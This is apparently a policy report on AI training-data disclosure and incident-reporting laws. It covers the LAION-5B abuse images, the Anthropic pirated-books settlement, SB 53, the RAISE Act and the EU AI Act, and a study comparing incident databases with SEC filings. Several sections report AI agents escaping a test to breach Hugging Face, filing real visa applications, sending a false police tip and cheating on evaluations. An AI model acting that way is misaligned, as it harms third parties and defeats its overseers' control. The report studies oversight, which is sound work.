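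#### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built LAION-5B so that researchers could study image models openly. The dataset consisted of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. Stability AI used it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that child-protection organisations already knew about many of the images.

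Before Thiel's finding, anti-abuse researchers believed that some image generators produced abusive pictures of children by combining adult pornography with innocent photos of children (Fortune, 2023). The finding didn't prove that the abuse images in the training data caused those outputs, but it showed that the researchers had been wrong to assume the data contained none. Nobody could have established that from the outputs alone.

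LAION withdrew the dataset at once. According to LAION (2024), it then looked for suspect links using hashes, short codes computed from a file that are the same for every identical copy. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, and LAION compared these with the hashes it had already computed for its own dataset, so it didn't have to open any images. It removed 2,236 links, probably more than half of them dead by then, and released a cleaned version of 5.5 billion links in August 2024. Human Rights Watch had meanwhile reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too.

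Cleaning the dataset did not fix the models that developers had already trained on it. Stanford's report recommended retiring those models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

LAION and Thiel drew different lessons from the episode. LAION argues that openness is the safest approach because anyone can inspect an open dataset and help correct it. It also complains that it first heard of the problem from a journalist, a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Thiel thought nobody should have released a scrape of the whole web without far more rigorous checks.

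The open release gave everyone who downloaded the dataset links to abuse images. But a company that scraped the same pages in private might well have collected the same images, and no outsider could have found them.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, has since given 404 Media's article a separate incident entry, which exists only because somebody searched the data first.

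#### The pirated books

The authors' suit against Anthropic also began with an open dataset. EleutherAI, a non-profit, had published a large text collection called The Pile and acknowledged in its documentation that one part, Books3, consisted almost entirely of copyrighted works. The developer who assembled Books3 had written on Twitter that it contained 196,640 books, all from a pirate site.

Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed with another law firm for the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors, uses two of Anthropic's disclosures to link the company to The Pile. In a 2021 research paper, Anthropic described a dataset that came mostly from The Pile and was 32% "internet books". In July 2024, a spokesperson confirmed to journalists that the company had used The Pile for Claude. The three authors sued the following month. They could name their own books because Books3,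 a collection of books in The Pile, was open to inspection, but they conceded that the full contents of Anthropic's data were "peculiarly within its knowledge".

The lawsuit revealed far more. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen and at least two million from another, PiLiMi. Books3 made up less than 3% of the total. The order also reports that Anthropic could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog". No training data summary would include this kind of internal decision, which Heald calls an operation.

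Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors who sued never alleged that Claude had given users an infringing copy of their work, and software filtered what the model produced, so there was no output for anyone to report as an incident.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the suit. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) describes the class as owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi, so the settlement doesn't cover Books3, the dataset that had made the suit possible. A second judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors and publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, at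 roughly $3,000 each.

Both cases support development disclosure, but they give little support to the summaries that the law now requires. Thiel searched an entire open dataset. The writers who sued Anthropic started from one and could then demand evidence through the court. A high-level summary of Anthropic's library could have mentioned copyrighted books, some of them purchased, without mentioning the pirate sites.

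Developers who disclose more about how they built a model also tend to expose themselves to more scrutiny. According to the complaint, OpenAI named two datasets, "books1" and "books2", in its early papers but did not reveal what was in them. The developer behind Books3 suspected that "books2" was a copy of LibGen but could not confirm it.

A developer with something to hide has little reason to be more specific. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through a law that lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues warn that a developer may rationally prefer that risk to the much larger risk of a copyright or privacy suit.

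### Fair data and fair behaviour

Overseers cannot reliably tell from training data whether a model will treat people fairly. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

Training data doesn't have to match the people who use the model, because developers can correct for gaps. Suppose 5% of the health questions in Northmere's training data come from people over 70, who make up about a quarter of the pharmacy chain's customers. If Northmere counts each of those questions six times, their share rises to 24%. It could make this correction while preparing the data or inside the training algorithm, and no public disclosure rule covers the algorithm. An auditor who saw only the original data would find a bias that Northmere had already corrected.

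Representative data isn't sufficient either, because an accurate record of the past includes past discrimination. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, cites a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it reproduced the gender bias in earlier hiring decisions. Later training can also introduce bias that the original data didn't contain, for instance if raters prefer answers written in a certain style.

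Training data is a better guide to where a model is likely to perform poorly. Yoo gives the example of weather forecasting, where AI models in early studies were more accurate than conventional forecasts and ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But the rarest extreme weather hardly appears in their training data, so even the models' supporters recommended using them alongside conventional methods. Similarly, a pharmacy that learned Northmere's data contained little about blood thinners would know what to test before letting Tilly talk to customers.

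### What source code adds

Publishing source code is perhaps the most obvious form of transparency, and it can be informative for simple systems. If a program scores loan applicants with a fixed formula, anyone who reads the code can see which facts about a person count and how much. Yoo accepts that publishing the code would reveal a formula that uses race, gender or religion directly.

A reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from whether a formula includes race. A formula that leaves race out may use something closely correlated with it, such as a postcode, and one that includes it may do so to correct for bias in the data.

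The code reveals much less about a general-purpose model. It sets out how a program should adjust the weights during training, but most of what the model can do depends on the resulting weights. If Northmere ran the same code on nothing but legal contracts, the model would be useless to a pharmacist. In the complaint, Lieff Cabraser quotes a researcher who writes that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". That is too strong, because reweighting and standing instructions can also change behaviour, but it is closer to the truth than the idea that one can read a model's behaviour from its code.

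People who want more openness have several replies. Yoo argues that code needs to come with information about the data, tests before release, and how the system behaves afterwards, since some problems appear only when many people use it.

In *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, proposes a minimum disclosure for every developer. Developers would list each dataset with its size and purpose, and each source with the conditions under which they obtained it. Hugging Face concedes that this wouldn't be enough for good oversight but considers it necessary, partly because models may have trained on test material, which makes their scores hard to trust unless the training data is known. The EU form falls short of this minimum because it leaves out the mix of sources.

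LAION wants whole datasets open so that other researchers can repeat studies and look for illegal material. Requiring this of every developer would run into practical problems. Matulionyte points out that publishing a complete dataset can mean publishing people's medical details and photographs. Some developers delete their data after training, and others train on data that stays with a third party.

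The case for opening data-processing code to inspection is stronger. Shen and colleagues note that regulators can use this code to check a developer's claims about how it processed data. The code records what the developer chose to keep and discard, and a regulator could read it without seeing anyone's medical history. At Northmere, it might reveal that the filter is biased toward authoritative-sounding forum posts, which the EU form lets the company leave out.

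## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

A regulator could not learn from Northmere's data-processing code that a customer of the pharmacy chain was in hospital. It would need an incident report, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would require anyone to file one about her, because lawmakers in both states had catastrophes in mind. EU law has a lower threshold, since serious harm to one person's health can be enough, but it applies only to certain systems and models.

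### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
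- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law considerably. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice isn't on that list, so Northmere would almost certainly have nothing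 to report in California even if Tilly's error put a thousand customers in hospital.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. It doesn't have to explain the cause, though the European Commission, OECD and CSET frameworks all call for an explanation.

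Members of the public can report incidents too, although the Office has to review only the developers' reports. The law's reporting section, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office must instead send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The maximum fine under the law is $1 million per violation, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

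New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, differs mainly in its deadline. Under *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't wait until its own investigation is complete. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

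In New York, developers report incidents to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which will produce its first yearly summary in 2028. On 10 November 2026, the state opened an online portal for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* reserves these penalties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, though smaller frontier developers must also report.

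### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and Article 55 requires it for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Both duties cover incidents that an AI system caused only indirectly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which industry has broadly criticized.

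Under Article 73, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or reasonably likely did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases. The provider may submit an incomplete report first, as long as a complete one follows. As with the training data rules, fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

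Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, reports that the first major amendment to the Act came into force that summer. The Commission had proposed it largely to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027, so the duty in Article 73 probably covers few systems so far.

Article 55 already requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The AI Office can enforce this requirement. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

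Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the reporting deadlines in days, which the Article does not. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of the deadlines, five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

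If its model posed systemic risk, Northmere might well have to report the woman's internal bleeding under Article 55. But it would first have to find out about the bleeding, most likely from the pharmacy chain.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What comes out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Any of four critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
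| RAISE Act, New York | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Article 73, EU | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most severe cases | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication |
| Article 55 and the code, EU | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | No undue delay; under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No routine publication |

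### The federal position in the United States

Congress has passed no law specifically for developers of highly capable AI. Merken and Scarcella explain that these developers have no general duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour if it hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Some incidents fall under older laws that apply to companies generally. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards.

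These laws protect investors, consumers and people whose data has leaked. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data has leaked and investors are unaffected.

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately report incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Within days, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The demand therefore preceded any procedure for meeting it, and it didn't come from a statute.

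A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers are training or testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and in doing so gets past the rules or safeguards its operator relies on to keep it within its task or under human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, unless an attacker's instructions were the primary cause.

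The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can report both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. This definition covers far more than SB 53 does, but companies have no legal duty to follow the guidance.

### One breach under every set of rules

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment without human direction and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later.

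California officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests why. Three of the four triggers require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur, since nobody died or suffered an injury and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. That leaves deception, which has several elements:

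- The models had to deceive OpenAI. They did bypass its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide this.
- The deception had to happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This is arguably true, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in a closed environment and doesn't seem to have planned for an attack on a real company.
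- The event had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

All of these have to be true at once. The developer also has to judge them before reporting, although it may take an investigation to learn whether a model was being deceptive or how much danger it poses. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are meant to produce such information. The answer in California may not be final either. In December, the office of state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still considered it unclear whether the breach was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

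New York's law was not yet in force in July, but it has the same four triggers and would probably have produced the same result. Article 73 doesn't apply either, because the models were not part of a high-risk system in use. The federal guidance fits the case well, but the agencies didn't publish it until three months later.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) treat the breach as reportable under the Act but warn that future breaches may not be. The breach more easily qualifies as serious enough to report in the EU than in California, because OpenAI has signed the whole code of practice, which sets a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require that anyone was hurt.

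The weak point in EU law is that it may not apply to the model at all. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, describes the affected model as unreleased and the test as internal. But the incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful research model that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI held chiefly responsible and never released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its involvement would make the case for a duty to report much stronger. If a breach involved only unreleased models, the developer could argue that the Act didn't apply.

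The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could reasonably reply that a model inside another company's servers falls outside it, whatever the developer intended. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption works when a model escapes a supposedly contained test, and that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs an update.

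The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and a similar one involving an Anthropic model, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. It sent the requests although legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these events, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

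California's SB 53 requires reports only of very grave harm, but it doesn't exclude unreleased models, and reports must state whether the event was associated with internal use. EU law covers much smaller harms, but possibly not those that a model causes before its release.

### Events that companies disclosed by choice

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. As Hoefer recounts, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead, in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

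Anthropic told the government about this itself, though it is hard to see which law would have required it to. Nobody was hurt, no weights were stolen, and Hoefer's account doesn't suggest that the model tried to deceive Anthropic. Hoefer does think the event closely resembles the control incidents in the new federal guidance, because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process without anyone telling it to.

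The reporting deadlines in California and New York put no pressure on companies to detect incidents sooner, as another of Anthropic's disclosures shows. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They criticised the delay of roughly two months. Even if the event had been reportable in California, Anthropic could easily have met the 15-day deadline, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours would also have started only in September.

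OpenAI's record in the EU is less consistent. Its agents reportedly took over a public wiki in Germany, and the European Commission says OpenAI filed an incident report. The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which obligation OpenAI was meeting, if any. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an event must be before it must be reported.

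Outsiders can't easily criticise either decision without knowing the threshold. OpenAI may have reported the wiki out of caution and left out RubyGems because it thought the event too minor, or it may have failed to report something it should have.

These cases are a poor guide to what else has happened, because all of them became public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, says the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that rogue agents breached, and government evaluators. None of these sources is a mandatory reporting system. If a developer noticed a similar event, repaired the damage and kept quiet, the event wouldn't appear on any public list of incidents.

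### The case for reporting near misses and tests

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigation of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

Part of the argument for reporting near misses is that the reports can come before serious harm occurs. If a model contributed to 50 deaths, the government would hear about it without SB 53. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident laws in general add little to what the public will already know if only massive damage or loss of life triggers a report. They would at least require developers to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. More broadly, they would base the duty to report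 on how much the government or the public is likely to learn about risk. An unexpected event, an advanced capability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard could qualify.

Near misses are also more common than disasters, so they offer more to learn from. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Collecting them could help distinguish failures that tend to get worse from those that look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. It also mentions insurers as possible users of the information, because they need it to estimate risks.

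The case for covering incidents during testing and internal use is that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Models in testing may also run with fewer safeguards. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

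SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a risk assessment is not a report of an incident. Arnold and Llerena also argue that, unless the law sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

OpenAI now supports part of this case. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, becoming the first major developer to call for changes to a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposal would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would probably include the Hugging Face breach but not the visa applications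 or the false police tip, because neither of those seems to have exposed confidential information.

Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader bill in December that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones. The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face breach a case of actual harm, because nobody was hurt. It might have affected whether the breach met the deception trigger, since it is much easier to argue that an event increases the risk of one death than of 50. The lower threshold wouldn't help Tilly's customers unless the bill also covered conduct such as giving medical advice.

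### Would lower thresholds flood the authorities?

The usual worry about a low threshold is that officials would receive more reports than they could read and miss the serious ones among the trivial. Some evidence supports this. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a single round of testing could produce hundreds of reports.

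The problem would be worse if automatic monitoring triggered the reports. Suppose Northmere's agents complete a million tasks a day and do something dangerous in ten of them. A monitor that catches all ten, but also wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so around 99% of its alerts would be mistaken. An expert quoted by cep raises this issue about oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning. Finding the warning signs afterwards in a known case, the expert says, is very different from raising the alarm during everyday use.

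Vague definitions would increase the number of reports, because a cautious company will report anything that might qualify. Reporting also falls to engineers who may still be trying to contain the incident. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes an informal channel alongside formal reporting, in which developers voluntarily brief officials on new capabilities or early test results and the two sides agree on what is useful to share. This would keep the number of reports down, but developers would decide what to bring up, so officials would be least likely to hear about the events developers most wanted to keep quiet.

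A low reporting threshold need not cover every event. The federal guidance limits near misses to events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which would exclude most cheating on tests. The duty to report could also begin only after someone at the company has confirmed an alert, to keep false alarms from reaching the authority.

Arnold and Llerena would also vary the reporting burden. Developers could file short reports on a wide range of events and longer ones only on the worst. In an emergency, they could send a simple notice and fill in the details later, and they could combine less urgent events in a periodic report. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to drop a category of event once its risks are well understood.

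The number of incidents disclosed so far looks manageable. Lost Coast Outpost reports that companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in recent months. A legal duty to report would bring out more, perhaps many more, but a small staff could read several hundred one-page reports a year. It would be harder to find people who can judge them. Arnold and Llerena warn that governments will need more expertise and probably some help from outside auditors. A state emergency office is unlikely to have many AI specialists.

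New York may be able to test some of this without passing another law. The law fixes the definition of a critical safety incident, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the new office can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could, for example, ask the largest developers for a quarterly list of confirmed near misses and see how many they report before deciding how much detail to require.

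## How much harm do incident records capture?

Incident reports required by AI laws go to officials, so everyone else has to rely mainly on three public databases to learn how much harm AI systems cause. The people who run them rely mainly on press reports.

### Where the databases get their incidents

Volunteers send material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named people had sent 84% of them. These submissions had produced 1,460 incidents at the time. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

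The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, including some duplicates. Because the software processes news in four-day windows, it may count an injury again when an article about a lawsuit appears months later. The monitor also picks up articles about trends that describe no particular event.

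The third database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", so it excludes harms that develop slowly or stay private.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, make a record of it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the harms reaching each filter passed through it, one in 64 would reach the database.

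The case of the woman who took Tilly's advice would probably not get past the second filter. Her hospital notes would list a blood thinner and a painkiller, and a doctor would have no particular reason to ask where she got the idea of combining them. By contrast, an event is almost certain to get an entry if a chatbot shocks an American user, the conversation spreads on social media and the company apologises.

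Companies that monitor their own systems miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### What incident records do well

Incident records are incomplete, but their great advantage over any account of how a developer built a model is that they concern harm that actually happened. People can use them without first explaining the model's behavior. If three of the pharmacy chain's customers were in hospital after similar answers, a regulator could tell the chain to stop giving those answers before anyone had worked out whether the forum posts or the raters had caused them. Incident records can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for.

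Incident records are especially good at exposing recurring faults. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, changed its software because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Reports of the same behaviour continued, and federal regulators are now investigating whether the fix worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The investigation covers nearly 2,900 vehicles. Even if Waymo had published a full description of the new software and its training, readers would still have needed reports from the road to tell whether the cars had stopped passing school buses illegally.

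Repeated incidents also help to separate a fault from bad luck. One driverless car getting in the way of a fire engine might be a fluke, but in July 2026 the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

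### Comparing the databases with what companies tell investors

If companies reported their own incidents, it would matter less that the databases depend on journalists. One place to look for such reports is companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. A company that sells securities to the American public must describe its material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The filings are public, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them. Some economists expect harm to other people to appear there eventually, because it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company.

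In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation. They combined the three databases and removed duplicates and hazards, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident.

A filing written before an incident can't describe it, so the researchers matched incidents to filings by type of risk. They took 24 types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false or misleading information, from an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository. A language model assigned a type to every incident and to every passage in the filings that warned of harm from AI. The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it afterwards disclosed it in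 its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

The comparison excluded most incidents, leaving 1,901. In 6,771 cases, no company involved was registered with the SEC. In another 329, a suitable filing was missing either before or after the incident.

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

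So half of the incidents were of a type that the company did not disclose either before or afterwards. Coverage varied widely by kind of harm. The filings covered 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or is compromised by an attack. They covered four of the 169 incidents (2%) that Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which damage the supply of information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

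Two events from November 2024 illustrate the gap. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of risk in its filings before and after the event. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet mentioned nothing like this in either filing.

Coverage has improved, with companies failing to disclose the relevant type of risk in 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies' own incidents seem to explain little of this improvement. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Companies that had already disclosed the risk usually left the passage unchanged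 after an incident or changed it without adding anything relevant.

Companies reported the incident itself in their SEC filings in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. This figure excludes reports made elsewhere, such as a carmaker's crash report to NHTSA or a developer's blog post about a failure.

#### How well the match holds up

A human coder checked the language model's work on 100 incidents and 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on the passages (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The original model and a second one then reread 94 incidents that the filings supposedly covered. Each concluded that in 89 of them the passage described the kind of harm that had occurred. But nearly half of those passages were very general. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for an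 incident in which a chatbot made things up.

The result might also depend on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, companies still failed to disclose 42% of incidents. When the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm as disclosure, the figure fell to 26%.

A company that warns of many risks will match many incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. On average, companies had disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap in disclosure between system failures and social system harms also doesn't simply reflect differences between careful and careless companies. Among the 13 companies that had both, the gap was 52 percentage points, close to the 61 points in the whole sample.

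#### What the match cannot show

A match means only that a company had warned of a kind of harm. The company may not have described the event or told anybody affected, so the 50% that the filings cover is an upper limit.

A missing match also doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because what counts as material depends on the size of the business. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, possibly because no single AI failure matters much to a company that large. The researchers observed filings, not costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company didn't disclose.

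The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Because the researchers started from the databases, they could compare filings only with harms the press had already reported. The study therefore shows much about which known harms companies mention, but it doesn't measure how many harms remain unknown.

### Harms that never become an event

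Harms are hard to record as incidents when they build up slowly, affect many people slightly or escape the victim's notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three databases, lists dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion among the harms that rarely produce a single reportable event. If a teenager gradually stops seeing friends, for example, no one can give a date for the harm. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account, because every record came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

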